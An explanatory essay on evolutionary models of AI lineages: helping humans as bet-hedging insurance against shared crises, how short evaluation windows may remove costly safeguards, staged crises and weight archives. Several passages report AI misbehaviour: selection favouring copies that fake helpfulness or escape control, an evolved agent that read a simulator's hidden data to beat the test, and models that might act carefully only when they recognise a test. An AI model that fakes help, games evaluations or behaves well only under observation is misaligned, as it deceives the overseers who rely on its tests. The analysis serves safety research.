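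## A model in which helping humans is an AI lineage's insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes a rare crisis, which the market experiment lacked. Copies of an AI model share weights and often data centres, so a single fault can stop all of them. If people then give priority to restoring the copies that have helped them, helping acts as insurance for the lineage. It uses resources in ordinary times but makes the lineage more likely to recover after a breakdown. The model gives how much helping natural selection would favour under these conditions.

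### Copies that fail together

The individual in the model is a copy, which is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one standard-sized model. A lineage is a set of copies with the same inherited policy, such as one company's model family. An *AI generation* is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts roughly three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 of them. A copy's offspring are the copies that its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

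In each generation, an AI copy can either put all its resources into replicating itself or spend a share c of them on a service to humans, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second choice *aligned*. The inherited trait is the *aligned share*, f, the probability that a copy helps. In a large lineage, f is also the share of copies that help.

A crisis comes with probability p in each generation and affects every copy at once. It might be a fault in the shared weights, a failure of the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. A copy then leaves offspring only if something restores it. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. Each copy they restore leaves H offspring. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, which adds A offspring per copy, whether or not the copy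 is helpful. In a normal generation, an unhelpful copy leaves m offspring. The average numbers of offspring are as follows.

| | Crisis (probability p) | Normal generation (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | sH + A | m(1 − c) |
| Unhelpful copy | (1 − s)H + A | m |

### How much helping selection favours

Growth multiplies here too, so the lineage with the highest geometric mean fitness, W, wins in the long run. From the table,

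ln W = p ln[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)].

More helping raises the first term and lowers the second. In the simplest case, people restore every helpful copy and no unhelpful one (s = 1), and the lineage cannot restore itself (A = 0). The parts that depend on f are then p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf). At the best share, a small increase in f gains as much in crises as it loses in normal generations:

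p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f* = p/c.

Suppose crises have a 2% chance per generation and helping takes 5% of a copy's resources, so f* = 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. With two AI generations a year, a crisis happens about once every 25 years. The next table compares four lineages under these conditions, with m = 1.5 and H = 1.

| Aligned share | Normal generation | Crisis | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
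|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.470 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.1 | 1.465 | 1.414 |
| 0.4 | 1.47 | 0.4 | 1.449 | 1.432 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.0 | 1.417 | 1.415 |

A lineage that never helps has the highest arithmetic mean fitness but disappears in the first crisis. The 40% lineage has a somewhat lower mean but grows fastest in the long run. One inherited policy produces both helping and non-helping copies, so this is diversified bet hedging in the strict sense. Helping would stop being a hedge if H were above about 3.7, because it would then raise the arithmetic mean as well.

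Multiplying f* by c gives p, so the best lineage gives up a share p of its normal growth to help humans, here 2%. If each helping copy gave up twice as much growth, half as many copies would help. If each gave up less than a share p, all of them would help.

When people make mistakes or the lineage can restore itself, the best share is smaller. As long as s is above one half, the general result is

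f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1),

with negative values counting as 0 and values above 1 counting as 1. The first deduction is for human restoration that reaches unhelpful copies. The second is for the lineage's own restoration, and its size depends on the ratio of that capacity to the human one.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (A/H) | First deduction | Second deduction | Best aligned share |
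|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 |

Modest errors matter this much because they save the lineage that never helps. At 90% accuracy, that lineage still gets a tenth of the human restoration without giving up anything to help. Below about 78% accuracy, selection favours not helping at all.

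### When helping stops being worthwhile

When restoration is the only reward for helping, the aligned share cannot exceed p/c. If a crisis came once in 1,000 generations instead of once in 50, at most 2% of copies would help, and people would need to be more than 98% accurate to sustain even that share. In this model, a more reliable AI industry would therefore give its systems less reason to be useful to people.

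A lineage's ability to restore itself has a similar effect. At 90% accuracy, helping disappears once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 23% of the human capacity. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages that must give up growth to build this capacity. In the example, each unit of growth a lineage gives up for helping brings it 16H units of restoration. If a unit put into its own recovery system brought more than that, selection would switch from helping to self-reliance all at once. The lineage would still be insured, but humans would no longer benefit from the growth it gives up. Farmers made seed dormancy unnecessary in much the same way by storing grain.

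This condition may be easier to meet than the word "autonomous" suggests. Weights are files, so a company with a backup can restore helpful and unhelpful copies alike. In the formula, such a backup has the same effect as self-restoration, even though people made it. The insurance argument is therefore weak for ordinary technical faults. It is more plausible for a shutdown after which people decide whether to switch each system back on.

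The human side of the bargain can fail as well. Someone has to find out which systems have been helpful, and people who make no effort to do so may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection between two inherited human types, and the type that makes the effort dies out if everyone shares the benefits equally. Inheritance seems a poor description of how people decide which software to support, since laws and companies change much faster than human populations, but the free-rider problem does not depend on inheritance.

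Most of these difficulties are avoided if people also reward copies in normal generations, with the same accuracy. If accuracy is 90% and full alignment reduces a copy's normal growth by 5%, a reward worth 6.25% of that growth is enough to make full alignment the best policy, however rare crises are. Helping then benefits a copy in every generation, so it is no longer an insurance-like trait.

### Quiet periods

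Between crises, less helpful lineages outgrow more helpful ones. A lineage with an aligned share of 0.4 loses 2% per generation relative to one that never helps, so after 50 generations without a crisis its relative size is 36% of what it was. Periods that long are common, since the chance of no crisis in 50 generations is also 36%.

Lo and Zhao simulated six lineages with aligned shares from 0 to 1, in conditions where the best share was 0.5. The first crisis eliminated the lineage that never helped. After that, runs of crises favoured the most helpful lineages and quiet periods favoured the less helpful ones, until the lineage at 0.5 became the most common.

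If people restore copies without regard to their behaviour, helping gives no advantage in a crisis, and in each normal generation a fully aligned lineage still shrinks by 5% relative to one that never helps. After 50 generations, its relative size is about 0.95^50, or 8%, of its starting value. If people lost the power to decide which systems could run, the alignment they had imposed that way might therefore fade within a human generation.

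Where people continue to target their support, the change is much slower. In three simulated cases, Lo and Zhao started with populations that penalties and rewards had made mostly helpful, then removed both. Over the first 50 generations, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 in every case, although the long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to come within 0.05 of those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

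A helpful lineage that starts out rare also spreads slowly. In the example with 90% accuracy, the best lineage gains on the one that never helps by slightly less than 1% per generation on average. If it started at a hundredth of its rival's size, it would need at least 475 generations on average to catch up. AI development is unlikely to keep the same form for that long, so the direction of selection in this model is more informative than the end point.

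AI systems may also change by faster means than selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection among fixed policies with a process in which systems learn and pass on what they have learned, and with one in which they also generate and test variants of themselves. When learning is effective enough, systems that learn adapt faster than under selection alone, and those that also test variants adapt faster still. But if the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants leads the system to the wrong behaviour sooner.

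### An older model of guessing and survival

The mathematics comes from Brennan and Lo (2011), *The Origin of Behavior*, which is not about AI. In that model, each individual chooses once in its life between actions a and b, and inherits only a probability of choosing a. In 60% of generations, a leads to three offspring and b to none. In the other 40%, b leads to three and a to none.

An individual that always chooses *a* has the most offspring on average, 1.8 against 1.56 for one that chooses *a* 60% of the time. But a lineage that always chose *a* would die out in the first generation in which *a* failed. The lineage that grows fastest chooses *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time. Brennan and Lo call this behaviour *growth-optimal*, to distinguish it from the behaviour that is best for an individual.

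Choosing each option as often as it succeeds is known as *probability matching*. People do something similar when they guess the tosses of a biased coin. If heads comes up 60% of the time, they tend to guess heads about 60% of the time and are right in 52% of cases, but always guessing heads would make them right in 60%. Researchers have reported the same habit in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. Brennan and Lo propose that natural selection produced it. Their model shows that selection could do so, but the habit may have other causes, since a wrong guess in a laboratory does not end a lineage.

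Exact matching depends on success being all or nothing. If each action is much worse than the other in one kind of generation, the best mixture is close to matching. If one action is good enough in both kinds, a lineage should always choose it. This explains why f* in the AI model is p/c instead of p. An unhelpful copy may lose everything in a crisis, but a helpful one loses only a share c in a normal generation. As c approaches 1, f* approaches p, which is exact matching.

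The same rule was already known in biology and gambling. It holds for Cohen's seeds when good years are very productive. Brennan and Lo describe their result as a generalisation of the "adaptive coin-flipping" that William Cooper and Robert Kaplan proposed in 1982, and note that they use the same measure of success as Seger and Brockmann. John Kelly proposed the rule for betting in 1956. A gambler's money grows fastest when it is divided among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

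Like other hedges, this one is useful only if members of a lineage share their luck. If each individual in the 60/40 example has its own luck, a lineage that always chooses option a grows 17.6% faster per generation than the best lineage does under shared luck. After 50 generations, it is about 3,325 times as large.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out an intermediate case for AI agents. Each agent can either complete a task, which brings a reward 80% of the time, or follow a rule of conduct, which brings a reward the other 20% of the time. The best share of copies to put on the task is 80% if all copies always face the same situation, and 100% if each copy always faces its own. If the copies face the same situation in half of the generations, the best share is 88%.

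### Copies that all act alike

A lineage can hedge this way only if some of its copies help while others do not. Lo and Zhao assume that copies choose independently, which they consider most natural when people deploy the copies separately. But the shared weights that make copies fail together also make them likely to behave alike.

They therefore consider the opposite extreme, in which every copy of a lineage makes the same choice in each generation. The logarithm of geometric mean fitness is then linear in f, so the best share is either 0 or 1 unless there is an exact tie. In the example with 90% accuracy and no self-restoration, independent copies should help 28% of the time, but identical copies should never help. Helping becomes worthwhile for identical copies only if people are at least 92.5% accurate, and then every copy should help. Even with perfect targeting, identical copies should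 stop helping once the lineage's own capacity for restoration exceeds about 9% of the human capacity, compared with 41% for independent copies.

Copies that behave alike could still hedge. Suppose every copy spent 40% of its effort on helping, and people restored each one with a probability proportional to that effort. The formulas would be the same as for a lineage in which 40% of copies help, but the strategy would be conservative bet hedging rather than diversified bet hedging. It would work only if people rewarded degrees of helpfulness. If they restored every copy above some minimum, selection would favour copies that barely met it, like the simulated birds that nested just above the highest flood.

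### Generation length, appearances and missing data

Lo and Zhao warn that the limit p/c depends on how long a generation is. If a generation doubles from six months to a year, the chance of a crisis in each generation rises from 2% to nearly 4%. If helping still takes 5% of the resources that a copy can reinvest at the end of the generation, the optimal aligned share rises from 0.40 to 0.79. But if growth compounds within the generation, so that a year of helping takes 9.75%, the share rises only to about 0.41. Anyone applying the formula to real systems would have to establish when earnings turn into new copies.

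In this model, "alignment" also has a narrower meaning than in most writing on AI safety, where it often concerns a system's goals. Here it refers only to what a copy does and how that affects reproduction. A system that helps people for their own sake counts the same as one that helps only because helpful systems get restored, although the two might behave very differently once they no longer needed restoration.

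Selection can even favour systems that only look helpful. In a version without crises, Lo and Zhao let people reduce the offspring of copies they judge unhelpful, and assume that 10% of these judgements are wrong. Helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, faking help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Real helpers do best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's offspring. Openly selfish copies do better under a lighter penalty, and fakers do better under a heavier one because people sometimes punish real helpers by mistake but never catch fakers.

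None of the model's main quantities comes from data. To see how much they matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they describe as illustrative, with crisis probabilities from 0.1% to 5% and costs of helping from 2% to 50%. In every combination, lineages depended entirely on humans for restoration. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of the combinations. In 2.4%, it favoured enough to offset the harm that the model assumes unhelpful copies do to the human population. With a 20% reward in normal times, that share rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not forecasts. The crisis probability is especially uncertain, because nobody has a record of failures like those in the model, in which every unrestored copy disappears.

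## Would short evaluation windows remove insurance-like traits from AI systems?

Nobody knows how often AI systems will face a crisis, but if crises are rare, a short test will seldom include one. This suggests a simple argument that selection will remove insurance-like traits from AI systems:

1. Some useful traits make a system slower, more expensive or less successful in ordinary use.
2. Developers and buyers choose between systems after short evaluations.
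3. Crises seldom happen during those evaluations.
4. Systems with these traits therefore lose to systems without them.

An *evaluation window* is the span of time or number of trials over which people compare systems before deciding which to keep. The argument works for some traits and some selection methods, but its three premises are not enough to establish its conclusion. A trait can survive a window without a crisis if its drawbacks are very small, or if a system that loses one comparison gets another chance. People can also deliberately keep a trait, whatever the test results.

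### Which traits have a cost

Insurance-like traits include pausing to check an answer, refusing dangerous requests, keeping spare computing capacity and trying varied methods. Spare capacity costs money because a company pays for idle computers. How much the other traits hurt a system's results depends on what the evaluation measures. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, careful calculation nearly disappeared where agents paid for every token. Fine-tuned models that stopped refusing dangerous requests, by contrast, seem to have lost a trait that their new tasks did not test.

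Checking can even raise a test score. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) describes a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI agent and builds on the versions that do well. In one set of tasks, agents answered numerical questions about companies' financial reports. Extra steps carried no penalty up to a spending limit, and a correct answer that went over the limit scored 0.9 instead of 1. The winning agent had evolved a second language model call to check and correct the first calculation. The program could favour this step because it improved answers to ordinary questions. On a set of visual puzzles, however, the program dropped a scheme for voting between several answers after concluding that voting had made good answers worse.

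More capable systems might also acquire such traits without anyone selecting for them, but work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives some reason to doubt this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Knowing when to stop and check is partly a matter of judgement, so it may improve more slowly than coding does. Slow improvement would not remove the trait, however, and the first premise fails for any trait that helps with ordinary work. The premise holds for traits that lower a system's evaluation score by using up resources and bring no benefit until a crisis.

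### How little an evaluation includes

Automated searches for better agents use some of the shortest windows. Borthwick and colleagues gave each search a budget of 1,500 evaluations, where one evaluation is one agent's attempt at one task. One search program, RoboPhD, compares three agents on the same 20 tasks in each round. Another, GEPA, tests a new candidate on only three tasks at first, then on 100 or 200 more if it does well.

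The budget also gives developers a reason to shorten the window. Borthwick and colleagues cut that second test from 200 tasks to 100 in GEPA and in another rival program, and the final agents scored higher in all eight comparisons. They attribute the higher scores to the extra candidates that the saved evaluations made possible.

Tests of finished models are larger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. The table shows how often tests of these sizes would include a situation that arises in one task out of 1,000.

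| Test | Tasks or queries | Chance of including the situation |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first test | 3 | 0.3% |
| RoboPhD, one round | 20 | 2% |
| GEPA, second test | 100 | 10% |
| METR tasks in Fithian's study | 228 | 20% |
| A larger evaluation set | 1,000 | 63% |

A billion queries would include it about a million times.

Running more queries helps an evaluation find rare requests, but does little to help it find a crisis that strikes every copy at once. Ten thousand queries run on one quiet afternoon all test the systems under the same quiet conditions, so the evaluation window has to be long in calendar time to include such a crisis.

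METR's tasks have become longer, but their length in hours measures difficulty, not how long anyone watched the model at work. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

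Long tasks are also scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test contained far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones.

Requests in a trial with a limited group of users are more realistic than those in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. But Jones and colleagues note that such a trial does not deal with changes over time. If crises came once every two years on average, a 30-day trial would have about a 4% chance of including one.

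The time between releases is short too. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company would release about 48 models in ten years, so a once-a-decade crisis would have only about a 2% chance of falling between any two consecutive releases. The second and third premises therefore look sound for crises that are years apart.

### Dropping the loser or letting it shrink

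When an evaluation window contains no crisis, its effect on a trait depends on how people use the result. In the opening example, with periods in place of years, each period has a one-in-ten chance of a crisis. The hedged type grows a tenth more slowly than the unhedged type in good periods, and each crisis improves its relative position tenfold. In a window of five periods, the chance of no crisis is 0.9^5, or 59%.

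Suppose a developer keeps only the better scorer after each window, and a new unhedged rival enters each time. The hedged type wins only if the window includes a crisis, and each window has a 41% chance of including one. The hedged type's chance of surviving three windows is therefore 0.41^3, or about 7%.

If both types instead keep growing in proportion to their success, a quiet window only shrinks the hedged type to 59% of its previous size relative to its rival. (This figure matches the chance of a quiet window because the cost of the hedge and the frequency of crises are both one tenth.)

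| Crises in five periods | Probability | If only the winner stays | If both keep growing, relative size of hedged type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | Hedged type goes | × 0.59 |
| 1 | 33% | Hedged type stays | × 6.6 |
| 2 or more | 8% | Hedged type stays | × 73 or more |

Under proportional growth, the trait's benefit in one crisis offsets its losses over about four quiet windows. *Winner-take-all selection* keeps only the best scorer of each round, so a type eliminated in a quiet window can't benefit from a later crisis.

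Selection is close to winner-take-all when a company picks one model for release, and closer to proportional growth when many buyers in a market choose separately. Even a winner-take-all developer can recover the trait if new candidates with it keep appearing. If a candidate with the trait and one without it compete in every window, the one with the trait wins 41% of the time. Traits that are easy to break and hard to rebuild, as spore formation is in bacteria, are most at risk.

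RoboPhD avoids dropping an agent after one bad round by giving each agent an Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with each win and falls with each loss. Borthwick and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of 20 tasks with three agents whose true accuracies were 70%, 69% and 68%. The Elo ratings ranked the best agent first 47% of the time, compared with 31% for a procedure that eliminated losers.

A longer memory would not be enough to save the hedged type, because Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin. With five-period windows, the hedged type loses narrowly in 59% of rounds and wins by a wide margin in 41%, so its rating would settle about 64 points below its rival's. Seven-period windows would put the hedged type ahead, since 52% of them include a crisis.

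*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) suggests that a short horizon need not work against hedging. It models two lineages that start at random sizes, where the larger one after a fixed number of generations wins. The strategy with the highest geometric mean fitness is the only one that both lineages can adopt without either gaining by switching. This holds for any number of generations, and low risks of extinction do not change it.

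The random starting sizes help to explain this, because they make which type finishes ahead depend on how much more one grows than the other. In the five-period example, suppose each type's starting size is equally likely to be anything between zero and the same maximum. A type that grows only 0.59 times as much as the other will still sometimes finish ahead because it started larger, but a type that the other outgrows by a factor of 6.6 rarely will. The hedged type then finishes ahead in about 56% of windows instead of 41%. So a developer who takes account of how much candidates win or lose by could protect some hedges without lengthening the window.

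No scoring rule helps if the window never includes a crisis. If crises come in one period out of 100, a window needs about 300 periods to have a 95% chance of including one, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. At that frequency, the hedge in the example would slow growth too much to be worth keeping, even in the long run. A hedge with the same benefit would be worthwhile if it slowed growth by less than about 2.3% per period, but 95% of five-period windows would include no crisis and show only the slower growth.

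### When there are only a few candidates

Developers often compare a handful of models, whereas biological populations contain thousands or billions of individuals. According to *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, selection favours hedging by a factor of R only if θN is above √R, where θ is the number of crises per generation and N is the number of individuals. With five candidates and a crisis every ten generations, θN is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1 even for R = 1, meaning no preference either way. Favouring hedging tenfold would require θN above 3.2, so five candidates would need crises in about two generations out of three.

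The analogy is probably weakest here. The formula assumes that a harmless mutation takes roughly N generations to spread by luck, but a developer who keeps one winner replaces the whole population in a single round. It is also unclear what N should count. A model may run as millions of copies, but if their weights are identical, selection has no differences to act on. It seems more sensible to count the competing versions, and users may create thousands of these by adapting a model. The formula's reasoning applies to AI systems better than its numbers do, because a crisis still has to come before the unhedged type takes over for the hedged type to survive.

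Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, also found in simulations that hedging can be harmful in a small population and beneficial in a larger one. This held for both conservative and diversified bet hedging, and with realistic values for a poppy and for *Salmonella*. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, cite an example from this work in which hedging becomes beneficial at a population of about 100. Earlier simulations by Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues suggested that small populations should be *more* cautious. The results differ because caution can protect a whole population from extinction even when its cautious members lose the competition within it.

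Short windows can also make a hedge look better than it is. Okabe and colleagues simulated populations that started with 100 individuals, in a world where two kinds of year were equally common. For about the first 30 generations, populations that hedged by producing two forms in equal numbers survived more often than populations specialised for one kind of year. After about 40 generations, one of the specialists survived slightly more often. The differences were so small that it took a million runs to confirm them, and every population was bound to die out eventually.

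Inaccurate selection partly protects costly traits. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, studied plasticity in environments that change more slowly than generations turn over, so its benefit does not show within a single generation. They propose that plasticity can evolve there as a by-product of inefficient short-term selection.

Evaluations of AI agents can be inefficient in the same sense. Borthwick and colleagues calculated that in a single round of 20 tasks, the most accurate of the three agents would come first only 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A safeguard that lowered accuracy by one percentage point would therefore survive many rounds. This protects only safeguards that reduce accuracy slightly, and the protection disappears as developers make their tests more accurate.

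### Staging the crisis

Developers can stage a crisis during testing instead of waiting for one. They can cut off a tool that an agent relies on, feed the agent corrupted data or send it dangerous requests. In the two-type example, the hedged type has the higher average score when crises occur in more than two of every eleven periods. Staging one crisis in every five-period window would exceed that frequency, so an ordinary comparison of averages would keep the hedged type.

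Whether these traits survive also depends on the rule for choosing winners. GEPA keeps every candidate that does best on at least one task in its second test, so an agent that outperforms the others only in a staged crisis can stay in the pool despite a poor average, as long as the test includes that crisis.

Jones and colleagues can estimate the risk of rare responses across far more queries than they test. They measure the probability that a given query will produce a particular harmful response, which may be tiny if the model almost always refuses the query. The highest probabilities in a set of queries rise in a regular way as the set grows. If p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. It might halve each time, for example.

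| Queries | −ln p | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows and extend the pattern to the others. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model's answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

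This is a substantial answer to the third premise when the danger is one unusual request among many ordinary ones, but a weaker one when a crisis changes the conditions themselves. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would resemble the tested ones, and they note that real attackers adapt to a model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They expect the pattern to hold for a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion, but did not test this.

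Staging a crisis to test AI systems also requires someone to imagine it. On Daphne Major, a test based on the drought of 1977 would have favoured large beaks, but the drought of 2004 killed large-beaked birds in greater numbers. AI models may not yet help much in devising new tests. METR asked models to design evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

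A system can also pass a staged test without having the trait. During the development of RoboPhD, Borthwick and colleagues gave one of the rival programs a simulated scheduling problem in which cheap computers could become unavailable without warning. The agent that program produced read future availability from the simulator's internal data and outscored every legitimate agent. The researchers redesigned the test to block this. A model that could recognise a staged crisis might likewise behave carefully only during the test. Selection on the test would then favour both recognising tests and coping with crises, so developers would need staged crises that are hard to tell from real use.

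### Valuing a crisis that has not happened

People can also keep a trait because they expect to need it, which natural selection cannot do. An engineer who knows that a power supply fails once in 20 years can install a backup without waiting for a failure. Wagner (2003), in *Risk management in biological evolution*, noted that economics had a well-developed theory of managing risks so rare that an individual may never face them in its lifetime, while evolutionary biology had almost none.

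A short record without crises is weak evidence against keeping a hedge. In the two-type example, the hedge is worth keeping if crises come more often than about once in 23 periods. To rule out crises that frequent with 95% confidence, a developer would need to see about 67 periods in a row without one, or more than 13 windows of five periods. A developer who drops the hedge after two or three quiet windows has seen only 10 to 15 periods.

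Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular payment. If an insurer charged less for systems with a safeguard, the safeguard would save its owner money even in periods without a crisis. But the insurer has to estimate the risk, and new AI systems have a short record. Bernoulli's merchant could estimate his risk because many ships had already made the voyage. Copies of a model can also fail together, so a single fault could bring claims from many customers at once, which is the kind of loss insurers are least able to absorb.

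A law requiring a safeguard applies to every competitor, so no company gains an advantage by dropping it, provided that inspectors can tell whether it is there. Inspectors could check for spare capacity fairly easily, but checking that a model stays careful in unfamiliar conditions would be much harder, because they would need the same kind of staged tests as developers. Lawmakers would also have to choose the safeguard before they knew what the crisis would be.

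Foresight therefore distinguishes AI development from natural selection, but it doesn't remove competitive pressure. A developer may know that a safeguard is worthwhile in the long run and still lose customers in the meantime to a rival without it. The argument that short evaluation windows would remove such safeguards is strongest where buyers see only the price and the test score, and where someone else bears most of the losses in a crisis.

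### Old weights in storage

An AI model that loses a competition need not be gone permanently, because its developer can store the weights and run them again later. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of later models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

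Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping the weights of retired models include research on past models, some users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare. An archive of weights resembles a seed bank, and it costs much less than keeping every model in use. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that Claude Opus 3 was the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but it has set no date.

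Stored weights would be most useful after a crisis that exposed a fault in newer models and left time to replace them. Suppose a new release no longer checked before it deleted files. The developer could bring back an older model that still did, or use it to train the habit into a new one. Restoring a model cannot undo harm already done, and it takes computing capacity that the crisis might have disabled. It also means giving up recent gains. According to Cotra, the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, so going back one release would have lost more than half of it.

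The archive also leaves out many of the systems that short windows eliminate. Anthropic's commitment covers models that it has released or used significantly, and a candidate that scores slightly lower than its rivals in an internal comparison may be neither. In that case, Anthropic would not have to keep it, even if it were the only version with a useful safeguard. Developers could archive rejected candidates too, but without records of how those candidates differed, they might not know which one to restore.
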